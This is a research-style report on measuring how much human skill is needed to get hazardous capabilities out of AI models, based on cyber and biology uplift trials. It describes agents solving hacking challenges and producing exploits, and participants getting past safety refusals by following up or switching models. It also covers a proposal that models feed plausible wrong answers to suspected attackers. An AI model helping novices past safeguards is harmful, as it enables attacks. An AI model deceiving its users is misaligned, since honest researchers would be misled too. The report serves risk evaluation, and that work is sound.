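# Measuring how much skill it takes to get dangerous capabilities out of AI models

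## What the expertise floor is

The expertise floor of a hazardous task is the lowest level of skill at which a person using a given AI system has a fair chance of succeeding. People who assess AI models for danger try to measure it because lack of skill has long kept many harmful acts rare. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risk, the people who could make a biological weapon barely overlap with those who want to, and AI could give would-be attackers the specialists' skills. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a similar statement from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm".

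Hacking provides a clear example. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult leading AI models. On the harder challenges, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI.

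RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that runs a model as an agent, which takes many steps by itself using tools such as a command line. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the humans did little except step in when a process hung. Challenges that people with some cybersecurity background had failed to solve with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot now seemed solvable by anyone who could install a program.

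This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting a new group of beginners, and nobody was defending the practice systems. The model and the software around it had also both changed since the trial, so the comparison cannot show which change made the difference. A usable definition of the floor has to separate these factors.

### The definition and its conditions

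The operator is the person who uses a model to attempt the task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act: a plain chat window is a very thin scaffold, Claude Code a much thicker one. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop people from using a model's abilities for harm. With these terms, the floor for a stated task is

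floor = the smallest k for which P(success | k, model, scaffold, safeguards, time, money) ≥ p

which is less forbidding than it looks. Take operators at skill level k, give them this model in this scaffold with these safeguards, allow them a fixed amount of time and money, and count how often they succeed. Repeat for every level of skill. The floor is the lowest level at which the success rate reaches p. If no level reaches it, the task has no floor under those conditions and is out of reach for everyone.

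Success has to be defined for a specific task, because writing a convincing plan for an attack and carrying out the attack are separate tasks, each with its own expertise floor.

Skill, the k in the formula, usually means training in the field of the task, though studies define its levels differently. Practice with AI tools also matters, and it changes over time. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this sort. One complained that researchers often conflate how well people use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a launch, when they had become much better at it. The floor for a model can therefore fall after release even if the model doesn't change.

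A sensible choice of the probability p depends on the consequences of failure. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. An operator who can leave an agent running overnight may easily make 22 attempts, while someone who needs weeks of laboratory work for each attempt probably will not. A floor stated without a time limit and a budget therefore means very little.

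Money is also a proxy for things other than skill, such as equipment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's expertise and resources to a ladder up to it. AI can add missing rungs by, for example, explaining uranium enrichment, but the explanation does not provide the centrifuges. A novice, a trained expert and a state are therefore at different distances from the gate even when they use the same model.

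A study of the expertise floor needs to state what safeguards the model had, because safeguards alone can change the result. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A model that anyone can download and strip of its refusals may have a lower floor than the same model behind a company's filters.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated tries or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test or to a user and the best that anyone could get out of it. Elicitation is not a separate term in the formula, but it enters through the other conditions. A skilled operator does more of it unaided, a good scaffold lets a beginner use elicitation work that somebody else has done, and a larger budget pays for more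 tries.

### Best performance, uplift and floor

Discussions of dangerous capabilities often confuse three quantities: a model's best performance, uplift, and the expertise floor. Best performance is how often the model succeeds without an operator's help when competent evaluators have elicited it well. Uplift is how much more often an operator succeeds with the model than the same kind of operator does with only a baseline, usually the internet without AI. The expertise floor is a level of human skill, whereas best performance is a success rate and uplift is a difference between success rates.

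An invented example shows how much they can differ. The table gives success rates on some task. Both AI columns use the same model, which succeeds 70% of the time when an agent scaffold runs it with no human help. Here p is 50%.

| Operator's skill | Internet only | Internet and chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no training | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| 1: one course in the field | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 2: degree in the field | 5% | 40% | 72% |
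| 3: working professional | 60% | 85% | 88% |
| 4: leading specialist | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| Floor | level 3 | level 3 | level 0 |

The chatbot raises the success rate of people with a degree from 5% to 40%. This is a large uplift, but the floor does not move because 40% is still below p. If p were 40%, the floor would drop to level 2, so a claim about the floor has to state p. Conversely, if people with a degree had already succeeded 48% of the time with the internet alone, a gain of only four points would have lowered the floor.

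In the agent column, the untrained operator does exactly as well as the model does alone, because the operator contributes only the request, so the expertise floor is zero. Something close to this may already have happened in hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find serious software flaws overnight, and by morning had a complete, working exploit (code that takes advantage of such a flaw). This is an anecdote without a success rate, and the engineers were skilled with computers, though they had almost no training in security.

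The choice of uplift measure also matters. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is their performance with conventional tools. A value of 5 means that people do five times as well with AI. When H is zero the ratio is infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that a model has made an incapable person capable. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish small gains from large ones. In the table, untrained operators go from 0% to 2% with the chatbot and from 0% to 70% with the agent, and the ratio is infinite both times.

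Real trials show the same separations. On the easiest challenge in the RAND trial, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically trained participants, though the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. On the harder challenges, the floor stayed above the skill level of nearly all participants for any reasonable p.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some using a search engine and others a model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The trial separately measured how much a model helped people write a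 plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve a finished one. The models produced expert-quality instructions across the four fields, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological one. A model can evidently produce expert-level text without making its users' plans much better than a search engine would. Because the participants all came from a restricted range of skill and produced plans rather than weapons, the trial measures uplift but doesn't establish the expertise floor for an actual attack.

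For the same reasons, a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that a model attempts alone, does not settle where the floor lies. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, but a benchmark covers only the AI alone. The floor will be higher than a good score suggests if operators ask poor questions, fail to notice wrong answers or cannot carry out the physical steps. It will be lower than a bad score suggests if operators can fill the gaps the model leaves, or if the evaluators did a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the scaffold in a benchmark is only one of many that an attacker might build. A benchmark comes closest to locating the floor when an agent does the entire job, but only if the test resembles the entire job, and a test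 on practice systems with no defenders does not.

### From capable people to expected harm

The floor matters for risk because it governs how many people could do the thing at all. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an early and blunt version of the argument: the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and the access to make one. A fuller version is a product:

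expected harm per year = people with the skill × share of them who intend harm × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use nearly this form. Their four factors are the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies similar quantities and adds a term for how a developer releases the model, since restricting access changes how many attackers can use it.

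*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that, among people worldwide with the money for an attempt, about 150,000 have a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million have neither. Each step down in the expertise floor therefore adds far more people than the step before it.

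He then supposes a future AI that raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a known virus from 1% to 11%, and that also helps with the practical side of an attack. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The probability would rise in proportion to the number of capable people only if intent were spread evenly among them. Here the number of people rises elevenfold and the probability about sevenfold, partly because most of the newcomers belong to groups in which he assumes the intention to cause an epidemic is rarer than among the biologists.

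These figures depend heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The low end is the same as his central estimate for a world without the AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates went from 0.1% to 0.6%.

He also gives each group a success rate instead of drawing a line at the floor. This is more useful for estimating harm, because the floor only summarises the curve of success against skill. In the invented table, untrained people with the chatbot are well below the floor and succeed 2% of the time, while the professionals succeed 85% of the time. If the untrained people outnumbered the professionals by a hundred to one and were equally likely to try, they would still account for more successful attacks.

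Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a model's capabilities alone are not enough to determine its risk. They say risk assessment involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A capability test identifies the hazard but gives only partial information about its frequency. It does not measure whether attackers will adopt the tool or what damage would follow. Murray and colleagues make the same criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks, which measure what models can do and therefore, in their view, only the source of the risk.

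Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such emails well and cheaply. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given out free domain names. Writing the emails seems never to have been the bottleneck, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

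The objection is correct but incomplete, and the product above already accounts for it, since a floor of zero yields no harm if nobody intends any. But the phishing case also shows that measuring the floor for one component of a crime can mislead. Attackers no longer needed skill at writing emails, but they still needed infrastructure and know-how for the rest of the operation, so the floor for the whole operation may hardly have moved. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves count a lower barrier to entry among the factors that lead attackers to adopt a tool, and a broader base of attackers among the factors that worsen its impact.

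It is uncertain how much of the added risk comes through that channel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, estimated that the AI available at the time raised total risk in seven of nine hacking scenarios. None of the four factors dominated, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

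## Sorting operators by skill

The definition of the expertise floor treats skill as a single quantity, k, but real operators are harder to rank. An operator using an AI model for help with a biological or hacking task draws on knowledge of the field, skill at using AI, and general technical ability, such as installing software and understanding error messages. The Anthropic engineers with the overnight exploit, for example, had technical ability but little knowledge of the field.

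### The parts of skill

Knowledge of the field is partly book knowledge and partly tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A biology student may be able to explain how cells divide but still fail to keep cell cultures alive.

Skill at using AI includes choosing a model, describing the problem well and noticing when an answer is wrong. It overlaps with knowledge of the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. It suggests that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can do both. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, warns that entry-level users can lack both the security knowledge to check an AI's output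 and the skill to direct it.

Active Site tried to even out participants' skill at using AI by giving everyone four hours of training before the trial. Among those with AI access, total use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Neither measure predicted who succeeded at growing cells, perhaps because people who use AI heavily don't necessarily use it skillfully. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

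General technical ability is easy to overlook because many studies give participants a working tool. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one beginner who had to learn an open-source program that runs AI agents for hacking. Learning and setting up the program took the whole first phase. The beginner later attempted five challenges from a past competition so that the results could be compared with those of its 29 contestants. One person's results can't establish the minimum skill needed, but the design at least includes getting the software to work as part of the task.

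When skill has three parts, there is usually no single minimum level. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 3, and two groups just reach the required success rate with some model. The programmers score 0 in biology, 2 in AI use and 2 in technical ability, while the biologists score 2, 1 and 0. Neither group ranks below the other, so the floor is a boundary made up of several combinations of scores. A new model or scaffold can change some of these combinations without changing the others. For example, an agent that needs a command line might make a task possible for the programmers without helping the biologists.

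Because skill has several parts, capable people are harder to count. Righetti's population estimates group people by degree, so two political scientists are counted together even if one runs AI agents every day and the other has never used a command line. Most people could also probably learn to run an agent much faster than they could learn laboratory technique, so a skill floor based on AI use and technical ability gives weaker protection than one based on training in the field.

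It is also unclear whether AI mostly makes up for a lack of expertise or mostly helps people who already have it. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a Hack The Box contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained more from AI than less skilled ones. In the RAND hacking trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more on the easiest challenge. The Hack The Box contest was not a randomized trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways too.

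### Whom the studies called novices

Most trials sort people by knowledge of the field and let the other parts of skill vary. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices biology problems that need only a computer. The table compares its recruits with those of Active Site, the RAND hacking trial that Aguirre and colleagues describe, and two Anthropic trials that Gupta and colleagues list in a comparison of earlier work.

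| Trial | Who took part | How the study established skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 novices with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR (a way of measuring DNA) | Entry rule, plus a 30-point survey of biology experience after the trial had begun |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on computers | 10 biology novices from fields outside science and engineering; 47 with a science or engineering background and Python programming | Participants' own reports of their background |
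| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 people in a novice tier and a technical tier | Skill tiers; the trial's summary states no cut-off |
| Anthropic, 2024, mixed weapons-related fields | 30 experts | No criterion in the comparison by Gupta and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory biology | 8 people | No criterion in the same comparison |

Active Site defined a novice by time spent doing laboratory work. Of its participants, 81% were undergraduates, half studied biological subjects, and about a third studied other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Many therefore lacked tacit knowledge much more than book knowledge. A survey awarded up to six points for each of five laboratory skills, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less out of 30. The average was about 5, roughly half of it from pipetting. Participants filled in the survey at the fifth session, so it described the group but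 did not screen anyone out.

Survey scores did not predict who succeeded at growing cells, perhaps because nearly everyone scored low. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with nearly double the odds of success. Participants averaged about 115 on that test, where the population average is 100. General ability may therefore also be part of skill, though none of the novice definitions in the table includes it. A trial of bright students could yield a lower estimate of the floor than a trial of average adults, even if both groups had the same few days of laboratory experience.

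Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Their recruits from English, philosophy and political science answered written questions, while those who knew Python did the coding tasks. Because the two groups did different tasks, comparing them cannot show how much a technical education adds. Some participants also had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them, so a novice in biology could be close to an expert in using AI.

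The word "expert" also covers people with very different skills. A doctorate in biology is easy to verify, but plant ecologists and virologists can both hold one, and only the virologist has practised anything like growing a virus. Trials of experts also measure something different from trials of novices, because AI may lower the skill a task requires without helping people who can already do it. Of the trials in the table, only RAND's gave the same challenges, with and without AI, to recruits at two levels of skill.

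*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* notes that people's own reports of their skill can be unreliable and that rigorous skills tests take a lot of resources. The project behind it needed competent hackers and screened 269 candidates to find 61. Screening for novices is harder because skilled applicants who want a paid place in the study can hide their experience and fail a hacking test on purpose, whereas unskilled applicants can't fake a pass.

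### Simulating skill with prompts

Researchers can vary the prompt instead of recruiting people at every skill level. An expert would presumably tell a model more than a novice would, so researchers might imitate both by giving the same agent more or less information. Lee, Worland and colleagues tried this at RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), using specialised biology software that normally takes training to operate.

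The researchers tested seven models released between February and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each model ran as an agent with a command line and web search, and had up to four hours per attempt. In one task, the agents had to reproduce scores from a published paper using a program that predicts how mutations in a virus affect antibodies' ability to recognize it. In the other, they had to redesign an existing protein using protein design software. The researchers checked whether the agents operated the software sensibly, but did not test whether any design would work in a laboratory.

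The lowest tier of prompt gave a basic description of the task and the minimum information required. The next tier added suggestions about how to approach it. Higher tiers added biological details and, in one version of the task, all the biological information the agent needed. Each tier after the first also included everything in the tier below it. Each agent made ten attempts per tier. The prompts gave hardly any help with running the code, because the imagined user understands some biology but has never used these programs.

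More detailed prompts did not reliably improve results. With the mutation program, they made no consistent difference. With the design program and a harmless fluorescent protein, the two most detailed prompts helped because they stated a requirement that many agents had missed. But Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on this task with the added suggestions than with the bare request, because it repeatedly made the same mistake in handling the data.

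With an influenza protein, many models did worse as the detail increased. Their most common error was to rely on a single data file when the task also needed a second source, and they made it more often at the higher tiers. Lee and colleagues speculate that the extra details focused the agents on the first file. The pattern is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 either refused the influenza version or ran into content filters.

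The effect was probably weak because the agents generally understood what to do and then failed through single missteps. The additional biological information addressed points they were not stuck on. Lee and colleagues conclude that even people with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

That finding concerns what an expert would write at the start, but much of an expert's advantage may come later. GPT-5.5 repeatedly submitted designs with a basic fault visible in its own output, and a biologist watching might have caught it. Other failures could have been corrected without any training. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the design task when it found that the computer had no graphics processor, even though it had been told in its instructions that the machine was adequate, and anyone could have told it to carry on. Lee and colleagues think that a diligent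 person, even one new to the software, might have prevented many of the failures. They did not test this, and the study has no human comparison group.

The lowest tier doesn't represent an untrained person either. Its prompts already contained the correct database reference for the protein, and the researchers had downloaded the software and installed its dependencies. The tiers differed only in book knowledge, since technical ability played no part and skill at using AI was fixed at one message with no follow-up. If an agent succeeds equally often at every tier, the skill floor for that step may lie below the lowest tier, or the prompts may not capture expertise, and there is no way to tell which from this experiment. Lee and colleagues caution that real people at different levels might write quite different prompts.

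In another part of the study, Lee and colleagues asked the agents to name a suitable program for a job. Many models scored around 80% when a question specified the function required. When it described a biological goal instead, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%, and even models that rarely refused did worse. Training in the field may therefore still help people turn a goal into a technical requirement. However, the two sets contained different questions, and the second may just have been harder.

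*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, uses eight hacking tasks that a "script kiddie", a low-skilled and opportunistic attacker, might realistically attempt. This choice of tasks reflects a novice's goals but doesn't simulate how a novice behaves. To imitate a novice more closely, a second model could play one through a whole conversation, with misunderstandings and follow-up questions. But that model would know much of the biology that a novice lacks, so it would have to invent believable mistakes. Researchers would need to compare its behaviour with transcripts of real beginners, such as the chat logs that Active Site recorded.

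### People and simulated users compared

Simulated users are far cheaper than human participants. The 153 participants in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours of paid laboratory time in total. Lee and colleagues' tiers required about 900 agent attempts of at most four hours each, and agents can work in parallel. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large human trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models change from week to week. In the Active Site trial, for example, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28.

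Agents are also easier to test repeatedly than people, who gain some experience from each attempt. An agent can start the same task ten times with no memory of earlier attempts, and researchers can change one sentence of the prompt between runs.

Tests with real people are more realistic than tests with simulated users, which can overestimate or underestimate what novices can do with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices who were using models, so a simulated user who only passes on the question would usually look more capable than a real novice. On one set of questions, however, the novices with AI beat every model working alone. Prompt tiers are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but they cannot yet be treated as measured levels of human skill.

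Human participants are imperfect substitutes for attackers too. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for good results. The researchers mention this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also gave participants little reason to persevere. In the RAND hacking trial, AI helped novices most with the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think part of the benefit was motivation to continue. A determined attacker already has that motivation, and so might do better without AI than the volunteers did and gain less from using it.

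The conditions of a trial can also make the task harder or easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site barred its participants from studying at home or asking anyone for advice, both of which a real attacker could do. But it also gave them a fully equipped laboratory, materials, and models without safety filters. They also did not need to hide. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

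How much this matters depends on the attacker. A bored volunteer may be a fair substitute for the opportunist Che and colleagues have in mind, since both may give up when the work gets tedious. Someone prepared to spend a year on a biological weapon is better compared with the most able and persistent participants, but a trial of 153 people contains too few of them to measure their success rate precisely.

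## Biology trials on computer tasks

Many trials of AI uplift in biology take place entirely at a computer, where participants answer questions or write plans. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they can only measure the minimum expertise needed to get the information right.

### The first trials, in 2024

Two trials published in January 2024 found no significant uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes one of them, a RAND exercise in which teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Graders found no significant difference between the plans of teams that had only the internet and those of teams that also had a language model. The models were public versions, and their refusals hindered the teams.

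OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people. Half had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the rest were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack, and specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

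GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Because OpenAI compared the groups on many measures, it used a stricter significance threshold to guard against chance findings, and none of the differences were significant. With 25 people in each arm, only a very large effect could have been. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. It also argues that the usual tests are poorly suited to this subject because they aim to prevent false alarms, when a missed danger could do far more harm.

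So these trials did not show that uplift was absent. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the limitations of both were too extensive for the findings to be conclusive.

GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools in OpenAI's trial, whereas later models can search the literature and work through a problem at length before answering. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments, give some idea of the progress. Experts average about 22%. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026. The expertise floor depends on how much of this ability a user who knows little biology can draw on.

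### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The trial by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to answer that question with computer tasks. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks. Ten answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions from one question to the next. The 47 programmers typically did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one condition.

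Participants had up to 90 minutes for most written questions, up to six hours for the longest, five hours for coding tasks and 13 hours for a virology design exercise. In the AI condition, they could put the same question to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the answers. They could also ask Gemini Deep Research for a long report once an hour. In the internet-only condition, they had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

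Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The interval is for a ratio of odds, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, 5% accuracy means odds of 5 to 95, and 18% means odds of 18 to 82. The ratio of those odds is 4.2, although 18% is only 3.6 times 5%.

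The average also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, objects that an accuracy of 17% is still low. That is fair, because if success means getting the answer right at least half the time, the minimum skill needed for the average task did not fall to the novices' level. But the scoring was harsh. On three of the written tests, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list, and the main score gave no credit for a partly correct answer. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being fully correct with four statements, and about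 1 in 1,000 with ten. Experts scored only 22% to 33% on these tests, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean incompetence.

AI made no significant difference on the long virology exercise, which came closest to a real project. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. If so, a good part of the models' value on the other tasks may have come from finding and explaining the relevant literature. The researchers also accidentally left a required part of the task out of the instructions to the human participants, and adjusted the marking to compensate. About 15 people attempted the exercise, too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

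*Novice Uplift?* also suggests that generous time limits, more than better models, explain why this trial found a large effect when earlier ones did not. The figures don't fit this explanation well. The 13-hour limit applied only to the exercise where AI did not help, while the virology test, which showed a fivefold difference, allowed 90 minutes. RAND's teams had far longer and showed no significant gain.

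### The comparison with experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four test sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. In its summary of the study, Scale AI concludes that a few hours with a model can sometimes approximate years of studying biology.

The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while experts had 15 to 30. Experts also worked without AI, so the comparison does not show that their training is no longer useful. Experts with the same models and time limit as the novices might have done much better than either group.

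The samples are also small. Two novices answered each of the 60 virology questions. Even if both had used AI and every answer were independent, the margin of error on their 27.7% score would be about 8 percentage points either way, which is larger than their 5.5-point lead over the experts. On the human pathogen test, the margin would be about 11 points and the lead was about 10. The true margins are wider because the same ten people supplied all the answers, so the answers were not independent.

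The ten participants were also not a random sample of the public. Some had experience testing AI models, and one mentioned past laboratory work when explaining how they had approached a question without AI. One was studying psychology with a concentration in neuroscience.

The comparison between novices with and without AI is much more reliable, because the same people worked under both conditions on the written questions. Zhang and colleagues list its weaknesses: participants knew which condition they were in, the choice of models changed partway through, and a few people found some of the questions posted online. None of these seems large enough to produce a fourfold or fivefold difference on the virology and pathogen tests.

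### When the model does better alone

Many of the novices would have scored higher by handing in a model's answer. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices using models. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%.

Part of the gap may come from comparing novices with the best model. A novice choosing among several models doesn't know in advance which will do best on a test, and the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of participants' messages.

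The participants' notes suggest another reason. Zhang and colleagues classified these notes with a language model and found that 83% of participants with AI had tried to check the models' answers. About half expressed doubt about which model to believe. One participant got conflicting answers from Claude and Gemini about a detail of a cell experiment and had to do outside research to settle it. A virologist might have settled it at once, but for a novice, checking is slow and can lead them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

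Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is a correlation, and people may have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models. Deferring would also be a bad habit when the models are wrong, and the participants were bad at noticing errors. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

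On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on open-ended problems. The evidence is thin. The set had 18 questions, so 27.8% equals five correct answers. It was also one of the two sets whose questions some participants had found online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

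For most of the other tests, the trial probably overestimates the minimum skill needed. The novices would have done better if they had pasted the question into the model and trusted its answer, and people may learn to do that quickly.

### What the trial found about refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining information relevant to both research and weapons, despite the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly limited dangerous use. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers did not ask participants directly about refusals. Participants wrote a paragraph or more after each task, and the 89.6% are those in whose notes a language model found no complaints about safety filters.

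The classification was also noisy. It recorded a refusal by an AI model for 25% of participants in the AI condition, but also for 22% of those in the internet-only condition, who were not supposed to use one. The published percentages for the AI condition all match fractions with a denominator of 77, although the whole study had 57 participants. The researchers may have counted some people once for each set of tasks, in which case 89.6% would be 69 out of 77 entries.

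*Novice Uplift?* makes the more basic objection that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. The post identifies the long virology exercise as the only likely exception. When Zhang and colleagues gave that exercise to four models without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. Human participants could switch to another model, but the study did not track whether they did so after a refusal. The safest reading is that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely obstructed people asking advanced but mostly ordinary biology questions. The trial barely tested how those safeguards would have handled requests for a weapon.

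The paper also proposes that plausible but wrong answers would deter attackers better than refusals, because attackers who are refused know to look elsewhere. The trial did not compare the two. The participants' overconfidence makes the idea believable, but a model that misleads suspected attackers would also sometimes mislead honest researchers.

### Trials by AI companies

Companies run their own trials before releasing a model and report them in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. In small early trials in 2025, Anthropic had groups of novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable, and it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

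Anthropic then tested people with far more training. In separate trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorate-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

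People using Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as an internet-only group. With Mythos Preview, participants earned an average of 0.64 of the available marks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The critical failures give a different impression:

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
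| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

The best protocol anyone produced with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and it would fail just as surely as one with seven. The uplift in marks was large, but there was no uplift in complete protocols because nobody produced one. With no successes among 12 people, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, so the result puts the floor above this level of training only if p is higher than that. The result also applies only to protocols written in 16 hours and never tried. People with a laboratory could find and correct some of the faults, though Anthropic stresses that carrying out even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts.

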